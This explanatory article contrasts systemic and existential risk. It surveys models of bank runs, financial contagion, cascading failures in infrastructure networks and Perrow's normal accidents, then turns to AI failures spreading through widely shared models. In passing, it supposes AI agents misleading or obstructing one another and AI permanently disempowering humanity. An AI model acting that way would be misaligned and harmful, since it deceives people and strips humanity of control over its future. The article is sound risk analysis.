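# Systemic and existential risk from AI: how they differ, and whether one can become the other

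## What do systemic risk and existential risk mean?

Systemic risk is the risk that a system stops working because failures spread through many of its parts or hit many of them at once. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Researchers and governments now apply both terms to artificial intelligence. "Systemic" describes how harm arises and spreads, while "existential" describes how severe and permanent the outcome is. A banking panic can be systemic without being existential, since it can be over within a year. Some events could in principle wipe out humanity without any failure spreading from one part of society to another.

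The two terms come from separate fields. Systemic risk came out of debates about global finance after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the 1970s, and the 2008 financial crisis made it widely known. Existential risk came from philosophy in the 2000s. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge observes that research on global catastrophes still has few connections to systemic risk, and that research on systemic risk rarely deals with worst cases.

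### Systemic risk

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, defined systemic risk in banking as the probability that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to individual parts of it. The sign of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts fail together. Kaufman and Scott found that economists used the term for several patterns. In one, a large shock hits most of the economy at about the same time. In another, Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and so on, though the original shock may have hit only A. In a third, one bank suffers a loss, and depositors who don't yet know which other banks hold similar investments withdraw their money from any bank that looks similar.

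In contagion, a failure passes from one part of a system to another through a direct link, such as a debt or a power line. In common exposure, many parts depend on the same thing, so one fault hits all of them without passing between them. In a cascade, each failure causes further failures.

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked which institutions and markets mattered to the whole financial system. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, reported that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the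 financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. If house prices fall and households spend less because they are poorer, the event is systemic only if some financial service also breaks down, for instance because banks have lost so much that they cut their lending. Trouble that stays inside the financial sector does not count. The definition reflects a problem with incentives, since each bank manages its own risks and returns and has little reason to consider the damage its failure would do to everyone else.

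The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had by then extended the term beyond finance. Its *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) called a risk systemic if it "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. In *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk*, Centeno, Nag and colleagues (2015) treated the whole world as one system of tightly coupled interactions that keeps information, capital, goods, services and people moving. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one place reaches others fast, with little slack to absorb it. In *Global Systemic Risk*, Callahan, Centeno and colleagues (2022), from the same Princeton research group, set three conditions for saying that such a system has collapsed. The event must critically impair the system's core function, its main cause must lie inside the system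 even if an outside shock triggered it, and the damage must show hysteresis, which means that the system does not recover once the original cause has gone.

All of these definitions concern how a whole system works, and all except the OECD's, which is the loosest, link the danger to how the system's parts connect or fail together. Systemic risk can apply to a system of any size, such as a town's water supply or world trade, whereas existential risk is always a risk to humanity.

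Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, think these definitions are too loose to be useful. They point out that the bankruptcy of a single firm, or even the lighting of a match, would qualify under Kaufman and Scott's definition, since in each case an entire system breaks down as its parts fail together. They object that under the OECD's definition, nobody can say how large the impact must be, or how heavily a society must depend on a system, before the risk counts as systemic. They base their own concept on examples (the financial crisis, climate change, tensions that could lead to a third world war). On their view, people face a systemic risk when a global system reaches a point from which several futures are possible and they regard some of those futures as catastrophic, a different category from merely undesirable.

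Making severity part of what "systemic" means deals with the match, but it also makes it hard to ask how severe a given systemic failure would be, which is much of what is in dispute about AI. A less drastic remedy is to name the system and what it does for people before asking whether it is at risk.

Some definitions of systemic risk also include harm that is hard to undo. *Defining Systemic Risk* (Hendricks, 2009) offers two definitions, one of which is the risk of a shift to a much worse equilibrium that self-reinforcing feedbacks make difficult to reverse. Hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause is removed, also suggests lasting harm. But harm that is difficult to reverse need not be permanent, and a financial system that took ten years to recover would still fit Hendricks's definition.

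Writers on AI sometimes use "systemic risk" more broadly, for any harm that reaches much of society. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term wherever a misbehaving system could affect a large part of a society by harming its values, assets or goods. Its examples range from a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid to the slow polarisation of opinion on social media. In European AI law, the term instead refers to wide-reaching harms from the most capable general-purpose AI models.

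### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a threat whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, gave a shorter version in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the set of futures still open to humanity. Bostrom's wording leaves some doubt about whether his definition covers a case specific to AI, in which humans die out but machines carry on a flourishing civilisation. In plainer usage, human extinction is an existential catastrophe even in that case.

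Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) define it as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. They use the death of at least 10% of humanity as a rough guide, not a strict threshold. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population.

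An existential catastrophe could end in any of three ways. The first is extinction, in which no humans remain. The second is unrecoverable collapse. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a global collapse as a rapid change after which the global system no longer provides most people with the means to live. It is unrecoverable if the survivors and their descendants never regain the capacity for a good long-term future. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and perhaps in comfort, but can never again steer their own future. Ord's third category is instead an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world locked into a bad form. Disempowerment by AI is slightly different because it might not look dystopian to those living through it.

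These outcomes differ from other global catastrophes because they are permanent. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and the civilisation that followed might last for a very long time. He expected most people to hold the opposite view. A war that killed 99% of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, even though it could in principle happen without any deaths.

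How much this line matters depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see little difference between losing 99% of them and losing all of them. But permanence also matters in practice, whatever one's ethics, because humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. After a banking crisis, regulators can study what went wrong and change the rules, and economists have many such crises to compare. Humanity has never gone through an existential catastrophe, so estimates of the risk have to rest on argument and on smaller events that may not resemble one.

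Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" in their own analysis because applying it requires value judgments about which outcomes are about as bad as extinction. Extinction itself needs no such judgment, but it is most of the argument about disempowerment, since people disagree about how much is lost if humanity is well looked after forever by machines it cannot overrule.

### How the two terms combine

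Since one term concerns the way harm spreads and the other its final severity, an event can be both, either or neither.

| | Existential | Not existential |
|---|---|---|
| **Systemic** | Failures spread through power, food and finance until civilisation collapses and never recovers (hypothetical) | The global financial crisis of 2008 |
| **Not systemic** | Vacuum collapse, a change in the physical state of empty space that would destroy the Earth (hypothetical) | A car accident |

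The car accident is the OECD's example of a risk that harms individuals but has only an isolated impact on society. Vacuum collapse comes from Arnscheidt and colleagues, and their use of such an exotic example suggests that more ordinary ones are hard to find. They argue that the global system, the worldwide web of economic, political and cultural relations on which most people rely, mediates almost all global catastrophic risk. Even an asteroid would do much of its harm through damaged infrastructure. The terms are independent in meaning, but in practice almost all large disasters would involve the connections between people and institutions. A single AI system able to kill everyone directly, before a chain of failures could develop, is a less exotic candidate for the same cell of the table as vacuum collapse.

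An event in the top right-hand cell is also an existential risk factor if it makes a later existential catastrophe more likely.

### Hazard, vulnerability and amplification

Splitting risk into its components helps show how a failure might move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Arnscheidt and colleagues criticize early work on global catastrophes for tending to equate risk with hazard. A hazard is the event or process that immediately threatens harm, such as an asteroid, a new virus or an advanced AI system. Risk also depends on a system's vulnerability, which determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. The same virus is more dangerous to a world with four billion air passengers a year, as in 2019, than to one with half as many, as in 2000.

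Amplification is the process by which a system turns a shock into harm much larger than the shock's direct effect. In March 2021, for example, one container ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal, and the cost ran to billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues add latent risk, which lies dormant until the system enters some other state. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the risk might be hard to see while the spraying continued, but temperatures would rise very quickly if a war or an economic collapse stopped it.

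Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and keep its essential functions. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the state of the world as a ball in a valley. A small shock pushes the ball up the slope, and stabilising feedbacks bring it back down. These feedbacks are responses that shrink a disturbance, as when regulators or users react to an early failure. A large enough shock pushes the ball over the ridge, and it then rolls into another valley without a further push. The deeper the first valley, the greater the resilience. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that this picture is greatly simplified and that amplification can happen even without a ridge.

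The picture of a ball in a valley does, however, connect systemic risk to existential risk. Stabilising feedbacks can hold a system in a bad state as firmly as in a good one, so whether a collapse is permanent depends on how hard it is to leave the bad state. That difficulty can't be judged well from the size of the shock that caused the collapse.

Connections between the parts of a system can make individual failures less likely but total failure more likely. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a borrowed image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall, all tied together. Each ladder is much less likely to fall than if it were untied, but if the ladders do fall, they all fall at once. As an invented example, suppose each untied ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a storm, independently of the others. On average one ladder falls per storm, and the chance of losing all 100 is 1 in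 10<sup>200</sup>. Now suppose that tying them together leaves a 0.1% chance that they all fall. The average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder per storm, so by the usual measure the ladders are ten times safer, but the chance of losing all of them has risen from practically zero to one in a thousand per storm. Someone who watched the tied ladders through a few dozen storms would very probably see none fall, and might conclude that tying them had removed the risk.

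Arnscheidt and colleagues think the parts of the modern world are becoming more dependent on one another. Trade and travel link more places, food production relies on a few staple grains and a few large companies, and most people depend for survival on technologies that no individual fully understands. They accept that these trends bring large benefits, including protection against small shocks. In their framework, AI may itself be the hazard, and it can also add to vulnerability, for example where farming comes to depend on it.

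### Misuse, accident and structure

Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that a focus on systems can hide the part that people play. A classification made specifically for AI deals with this more directly. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that most discussion sorted dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI system does harm that nobody intended. Both categories describe the last step before the harm, either a malicious person's act or a machine's failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a third category, structure, which covers how AI changes the circumstances in which people, firms and states make decisions, and how those circumstances shape AI in turn.

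One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missile launchers, a government might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. This could happen even if nobody misused the AI and it worked as its designers intended.

Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced that choice to commercial pressure that a software fix would not remove, including a worry that frequent braking would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars.

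Structural causes are different from systemic risk, though both concern how a whole system is arranged. The Arizona crash had structural causes but harmed very few people, and a systemic failure can begin with an ordinary accident, such as a faulty software update that thousands of firms install on the same day.

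## How do failures spread through finance and infrastructure?

An accident at one firm becomes a systemic failure only if something spreads the damage to other firms or hits them all at once. Economists have worked this out in most detail for banks, which keep careful records of who owes what to whom. Physicists and engineers have done similar work on power grids and other infrastructure, and some of their results look much like the economists'.

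### Bank runs

Banks let depositors withdraw their money at any time but lend it out for years. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed that a healthy bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. In their model, people deposit money without knowing how soon they will need it. The bank invests in projects that pay well if completed but return only the original stake if ended early. It promises early withdrawers a little more than their stake, which insures people against needing cash at a bad time.

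Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, a completed project returns 1.5 for every 1 invested, and the bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays them 22, the remaining 78 grows to 117, and each of the 80 people who waited gets 1.46, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting. If all 100 withdraw, however, the bank owes 110 and can raise only 100. It pays people in the order they arrive, so about 90 are paid and the rest get nothing. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw therefore does best to withdraw too, even if she knows that the bank's investments are sound.

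Each outcome is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by acting differently if the others don't. The tipping point lies between 72 and 73 withdrawals. If 72 people withdraw, those who wait get 1.11 each, slightly more than the 1.1 they could have had immediately, but if 73 withdraw, those who wait get 1.09 and would have done better to withdraw.

Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything could set off the change in expectations that starts a bank run. They contrasted this with a view they found in the economist Irving Fisher's 1911 work, that depositors run because a bank's risky investments have already lost too much to cover its deposits. Safer lending would prevent Fisher's kind of run but would not rule out Diamond and Dybvig's. Real runs are hard to sort into one kind or the other, because bad news about a bank's loans is also a good reason to expect other people to withdraw.

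A run does harm because it forces the bank to call in loans and cut short investments that would have paid off. Diamond and Dybvig examined two remedies. A bank can suspend withdrawals after paying out as much as it expects people to need, which reassures other depositors that there will be money left for them. This works well when the bank can predict how many people will need cash. When it can't, government deposit insurance works better, because a depositor who trusts the guarantee loses nothing by waiting, and the government can raise taxes to honour it. The bank in this model is vulnerable to runs because it promises early withdrawers more than their original stake. It could protect itself by promising no more than that stake, but then it would offer depositors nothing they couldn't get by holding the investments themselves.

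### Contagion through debts

Banks also fail because other banks don't pay them. Working out who can pay is awkward when firms owe money in circles, since what A can pay depends on what B pays, which may depend in turn on A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, found a way to settle all the debts at once. In their model no firm pays out more than it has, creditors come before shareholders, and a firm that falls short divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. In symbols, firm *i* pays

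p<sub>i</sub> = min(d<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ji</sub>p<sub>j</sub>),

where d<sub>i</sub> is its total debt, e<sub>i</sub> is the value of whatever it has apart from claims on the other firms, and a<sub>ji</sub> is the share of firm *j*'s payments that goes to *i*. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

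Their method for finding it also shows the order in which firms fail. It first assumes that everyone pays in full and identifies the firms that still could not meet their debts. It then recalculates everyone's payments with those firms in default, and repeats until there are no new defaults. A firm that fails in the first round would have failed even if everybody had paid it, whereas a firm that fails later does so because other firms defaulted.

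In a chain of three firms, A owes B 100 but can pay only 70. B owes C 100 and has 10 of other assets. C owes households 100 and has 5 of other assets. After A's payment, B has 80, so it defaults and pays C 80. C then has 85, so it also defaults and pays the households 85. Two more firms have failed, but the total loss is still the 30 that A failed to pay. B's owners lose the 10 their firm was worth, C's owners lose 5, and the households lose 15.

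Now suppose that each default by B or C also destroys 20% of the defaulter's assets, through legal fees, delays and hurried sales. B still has 80 but can pay out only 64. C then has 69 and can pay out only 55.2.

| | Default costs nothing | Default destroys 20% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| B pays C | 80 | 64 |
| C pays households | 85 | 55.2 |
| Loss to B's owners | 10 | 10 |
| Loss to C's owners | 5 | 5 |
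| Loss to households | 15 | 44.8 |
| **Total loss** | **30** | **59.8** |

The debts and A's failure to pay are the same in both columns. Links between firms determine who bears a loss, and they can cause firms to fail that had no part in the original trouble, but the loss grows only if something else adds to it.

In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) compared expected losses in a network of banks with those in an otherwise identical set of banks that owed each other nothing. They derived an upper limit on the ratio of the two, which simplifies to 1 + δ/(1 − β). Here δ is the highest probability that any bank's own investments lose enough to bankrupt it, and β is the largest share of any bank's liabilities that it owes to other financial firms. From European stress-test data they estimated β at 0.43. If no bank has more than a 1% chance of failing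 on its own account, the network adds at most 1.75% to expected losses. This count of losses is generous because it includes unpaid debts between banks even when the creditor bank merely passes the shortfall on. Adding bankruptcy costs equal to half of each defaulter's shortfall, which they considered large, raised the limit to 4.2%.

Bankruptcy costs can matter more in a particular case than on average. In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a bank at the centre of a small network has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four other banks, each of which can absorb a loss of 5. Without bankruptcy costs, the central bank has to lose more than 80 before the other four default, but with the same bankruptcy costs as before, a loss of 57 is enough.

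The low percentages are averages, which can hide a remote chance of total failure, as with the ladders tied together. The formula also rules out certain distributions in which extremely large losses are fairly common. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) argued that Glasserman and Young had in effect capped the size of the shocks by leaving out debts that a failing bank must pay before it pays other banks. In the 2015 paper's model, depositors, staff and taxes are paid first, so more of a large loss lands on the other banks. Glasserman and Young doubted that creditors can be ranked this way, because banks and non-banks often hold the same kind of debt.

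Glasserman and Young concluded that simple domino effects are a poor explanation for large losses from financial contagion, and that one should look for other channels, such as forced sales and lost confidence.

### Forced sales, lost confidence and common exposure

A firm in trouble may have to sell its assets quickly. The sale lowers their price, so other firms that hold the same kind of asset lose money too, even if they never lent the seller anything.

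Borrowing makes this much worse. A fund might hold assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own, and its lender might require the fund's own money to make up at least a tenth of its assets. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 and the debt is still 90, so the fund's own money shrinks to 8, which is enough to support assets of only 80. A loss of 2 has forced the fund to sell assets worth 18. If many funds are in the same position, their sales push prices down again and force another round of selling, even though each fund and each lender is acting sensibly.

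*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) simulates how failures spread among 1,000 banks. Each bank held 80% of its assets in mortgages and similar assets and 20% in loans to other banks. Its capital, which absorbs losses, equalled 4% of its assets. When a bank failed, it sold its mortgages. Gai and Kapadia assumed that the price would fall by 10% if failing banks sold a tenth of all the mortgages in the system. On those figures, a price fall of only 5% wipes out every bank's capital, and selling about 5% of the mortgages is enough to cause it.

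In Gai and Kapadia's model, forced asset sales made contagion worse but did not change the overall pattern, partly because unpaid debts alone already brought down most of the banks whenever contagion took hold. Gai and Kapadia thought they had probably understated the effect of these sales, since their banks sold assets only after defaulting, while real banks start selling earlier.

Losses can spread before anybody defaults or sells. If a borrower starts to look weak, the market value of its debts falls, and firms that hold those debts and value them at market prices must report a loss. Those firms then look weaker too. Glasserman and Young considered this channel much more important than one default causing another. They cited an estimate from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, that about two thirds of the losses banks attributed to the risk of their trading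 partners defaulting in 2007–2009 came from such markdowns and a third from defaults.

Common exposure can make many institutions fail together without any of these channels. A hundred banks that lent against property in the same city will all be in trouble if prices there collapse. From outside this may look like contagion, since the failures come close together and the weakest banks fail first. But the remedies are different. Limits on lending between banks would slow contagion, but they would not help banks that all hold the same bad loans.

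Common exposure may well be a greater danger than contagion. Glasserman and Young asked whether a group of banks was more likely to fail because one bank's losses spread to the rest or because each bank suffered its own losses. They favored contagion by assuming that the banks' own losses were independent, when in reality a recession hits many banks at once. Even so, in their example of one of Europe's five largest banks bringing down two others from the top 50, contagion was less likely than all three failing from their own losses, unless the two other banks were near the bottom of the list. Contagion became more likely relative to separate failures when they assumed that extreme losses were fairly common but still independent. But in an example where extreme losses tended to occur together, the banks were again more likely to fail from their own losses.

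### When does a chain of failures die out?

A simple rule from the mathematics of branching processes, also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, helps in thinking about cascades. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + R<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − R).

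With R at 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A small increase in R therefore adds many more failures when R is close to 1 than when it is low. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a chain of failures can keep growing until nothing is left that can fail.

Experience is a poor guide to which side of the line a system is on, because even with R at 1.1, many chains stop early by luck. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent chance events, about 82% of chains die out without becoming large.

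Gai and Kapadia found the same threshold in their banking model. They called a bank vulnerable if the default of a single borrower would bankrupt it, and asked how many other vulnerable banks a vulnerable bank owed money to on average. If that number was below one, contagion soon died out, but above one, a single failure could in principle spread through a large part of the system.

The rule assumes that R is fixed, but R usually changes during a cascade. It may fall as fewer vulnerable firms remain, or rise as the survivors lose capital and falling prices weaken firms that had looked safe.

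### Why connected networks absorb small shocks and spread large ones

More links between banks give losses more routes to spread, as more contacts do in most models of infectious disease, but a bank that divides its lending among more borrowers also loses less when one of them defaults. In Gai and Kapadia's model, a bank had capital equal to 4% of its assets and lent 20% of its assets to other banks, split evenly among its borrowers. It lost the whole loan when a borrower defaulted. A bank with four borrowers therefore lost 5% of its assets if one defaulted, which was more than its capital, so it failed too. A bank with eight borrowers lost only 2.5% and survived, but if two of the eight defaulted, it lost 5% and failed.

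Gai and Kapadia built 1,000 random networks of banks for each average number of borrowers per bank, and bankrupted one bank in each network. When banks had three or four borrowers on average, about 80% of the trials ended in contagion, which they defined as the failure of more than 5% of the system. When the average was above eight, contagion occurred in at most five of the 1,000 trials at each level, but whenever it did, every bank in the network failed. Most banks in these highly connected networks could survive one default, so failures rarely began to spread. If they did, a bank was likely to have several failing borrowers at once because it had lent to so many others.

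Gai and Kapadia called such systems robust yet fragile. They found that shocks of the same size had very different results depending on where they hit, and warned that a financial system's survival of past shocks is a poor guide to how it will handle the next one. Thinner capital made contagion worse, and the risk rose very quickly once capital fell to a critical level.

Gai and Kapadia make some harsh assumptions, especially that lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults. When they let lenders recover part of their money, contagion became less common but the broad pattern remained. They also reviewed studies of actual lending between banks, which found little scope for one failure to spread in the United States and Britain and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

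Acemoglu and colleagues reached a related result by varying the size of the shock. Their threshold is the total money the banks have left after paying their depositors and other prior claims. If banks owe each other enough for trouble to spread, and the shock is smaller than this total, the system is safest when every bank borrows equally from every other and least safe when the banks form a ring, each borrowing only from its neighbour. If the shock is larger than the total, the fully connected network becomes as bad as the ring, and every bank in it fails.

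Suppose ten banks all lend to one another, and each can absorb a loss of 5. If one bank loses 40, it absorbs 5 and passes on 35, or about 3.9 to each of the other nine. They can all bear that, so only the first bank fails. If it loses 60, it passes on 55, or about 6.1 each, and all ten fail. If the same banks are split into two groups of five, with no lending between the groups, a loss of 40 brings down all five banks in the affected group, because each of the other four has to absorb about 8.8. A loss of 60 also brings down only those five. In this example, the split causes four more failures when the shock is moderate and prevents five when it is very large.

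Acemoglu and colleagues proved the general version of this for banks of equal size. When shocks are large, groups of banks with only weak ties to one another do better than a fully connected system, because more of the loss falls on the failing banks' own depositors and other creditors outside the banking network. Anyone worried mainly about the worst case therefore has a good argument for accepting more frequent small failures in exchange for barriers that keep a very large one from reaching everybody. But the barriers impose costs every year, while the disaster they guard against may not happen for decades.

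### Overloads and coupled networks

Failures spread through a power grid by shifting load, rather than through unpaid debts. When a line fails, its electricity moves to other lines almost at once. If one of those now carries more than it safely can, protective equipment switches it off, which saves the line from damage but pushes still more load onto the rest.

Suppose five identical power lines can carry 100 units each, and one fails. If each was carrying 79, the load on the other four rises to just under 99 and they keep working. If each was carrying 81, it rises to just over 101 and all four switch off. The day before, an operator would have seen very little difference between the two cases. Spare capacity protects a grid as capital protects a bank, and it is just as tempting to cut after years without trouble. In real grids the load doesn't divide so evenly, and because electricity takes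 every available path, the next line to fail may be far from the first.

Infrastructure networks also depend on one another. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied how this dependence affects a system's ability to survive damage. They took two networks with the same number of nodes and paired each node in one with a node in the other, so that neither could work without its partner. To work, a node also had to stay connected to the main body of its own network. They then removed nodes at random.

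When power stations and computers depend on each other, failures can pass back and forth between them. Losing some power stations shuts down the computers that depend on them. This cuts other computers off from the main communication network, so they stop working and their partner power stations shut down. That may isolate still more power stations, and the cycle continues until nothing more fails or hardly anything is left.

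Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much damage a pair of coupled networks can take if their nodes are linked at random. A single random network holds together as long as the share of nodes surviving the initial damage is above 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. For two coupled networks, that share must exceed 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%.

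*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review of the field, explains that a single network breaks down continuously, while coupled networks break down abruptly. In a single network with four links per node, the connected part shrinks smoothly towards nothing as the damage increases. After the loss of 39% of its nodes, about 54% of the original network would still be connected. A coupled pair reaches its threshold at that same level of loss, with about 31% still working just before it and practically nothing just after.

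A single network with a few very well-connected hubs copes well with random failures, since most of them miss the hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupling networks together reverses this advantage. For the same average number of links, coupled networks with hubs were more vulnerable to random failures than coupled networks with more evenly spread links. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which is easy to cut off.

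The model is much stricter than any real grid because it has no batteries or backup generators, no operators who can run a plant by hand, and no nodes that work at half strength. It also counts every connected node as working, whatever its load. The 39% figure therefore shouldn't be used to predict how much damage a country's electricity supply could take. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks (2010)* also covers networks in which only some of the nodes need a partner. If enough nodes can work alone, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The more useful finding is that networks that look sturdy when engineers test them separately can be fragile in combination, and that a modest number of nodes able to work alone can make a large difference.

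### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

All of these models start from a known list of parts and connections. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that happen because nobody has such a list. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some technologies will occasionally produce serious accidents, however careful their operators are.

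Perrow described systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't readily understand. For example, if the cables for a pump and its backup run through the same duct, a fire there disables both, and operators who believe the pumps are independent look for the fault in the wrong place. Tight coupling leaves operators no time to work out what is happening. Perrow also used the term to mean that steps must follow a fixed order and few substitutes are available.

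Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling were each manageable without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and cause damage before anybody understands them. He called the result a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare.

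The usual remedy of adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control because there is no time to improvise. He didn't think an organisation could fully manage both, and he concluded that the world should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

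Other researchers found Perrow's view too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which seem to combine complexity with tight coupling, and found very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, a habit of reporting small errors, and a willingness to let junior staff take over decisions in an emergency. Critics also complained, fairly, that Perrow had given no way to measure either property, so after any accident one could decide that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled. A good safety record doesn't settle the dispute, because Perrow expected such accidents to be rare, and a few decades without one is roughly what both sides would predict. His two properties are probably more useful as things to look for in a system than as a way to predict how often accidents will happen.

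### Repair, adaptation and rescue

Most of these models leave out what people do once a failure has begun. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, nobody repairs a node. Gai and Kapadia's banks cannot raise new capital, stop lending to a doubtful borrower or merge with a stronger bank. Gai and Kapadia defended this by arguing that a financial crisis moves too fast for banks to change their behaviour, which is reasonable for a panic lasting days but much less so for one lasting a year. A 1999 draft of Eisenberg and Noe's paper mentions a "central bank" that could carry firms through a temporary shortage of cash, but only as a possible extension of the model. Diamond and Dybvig are the exception, since half of their argument is about how to stop a run.

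The omission matters because a rescue can contain a chain without preventing every failure. In the branching rule, if each failure would cause 1.2 others and the authorities block a quarter of those, R falls to 0.9. A chain that could have run through the entire system now has an expected total of ten failures. Banks may also help each other. Gai and Kapadia mention work by the economist Yaron Leitner, who argued that the threat of contagion can be useful because it gives banks that would fail together a motive to bail each other out.

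However, leaving people out of a model doesn't always make it too pessimistic. Depositors who run on a bank and funds that sell their assets are adapting too, and they make the damage worse. Whether people's reactions shrink a disturbance or amplify it depends on whether they gain by helping the system or by getting out first. Deposit insurance works by removing insured depositors' reason to withdraw before others do.

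The models also stop at the last failure, so they count how many parts have failed but not how long those parts stay out of action. Buldyrev and colleagues' model would give the same result for a grid whose protective switches have all tripped and one whose large transformers have all burned out, though engineers might restart the first within days and need years to rebuild the second.

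## How could AI cause or spread systemic failures?

AI could spread failures in some of the same ways that financial systems do. Many firms can depend on one model, AI agents can mislead or obstruct each other, and automated systems can react before anyone has time to step in. Chains of unpaid debts are less of a concern because AI systems rarely owe one another money. Researchers have good evidence that different models make the same mistakes, but almost none about how a large AI failure would unfold.

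### One fault in many places

Suppose ten firms each use an AI model to approve payments, and each firm's model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail on the same day is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. If all ten firms use the same model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, the chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
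|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1% |

A firm that looked only at its own record would see no difference between the two columns. An observer of the whole group might even prefer the shared model, because it has far fewer days with any failure.

If only a tenth of each firm's risk comes from something all ten share, such as a cloud service, the chance that they all fail is about 0.1%. That is still 10<sup>17</sup> times the chance if their failures were independent. Multiplying the failure rates of separate systems therefore gives an answer that is far too low if they share even a small dependency.

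According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can reach several sectors at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, cites an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. The models also depend on data centres and chips. A cloud outage immediately stops every model running on the affected servers, whereas a break in the chip supply leaves existing machines running and gives people more time to adjust.

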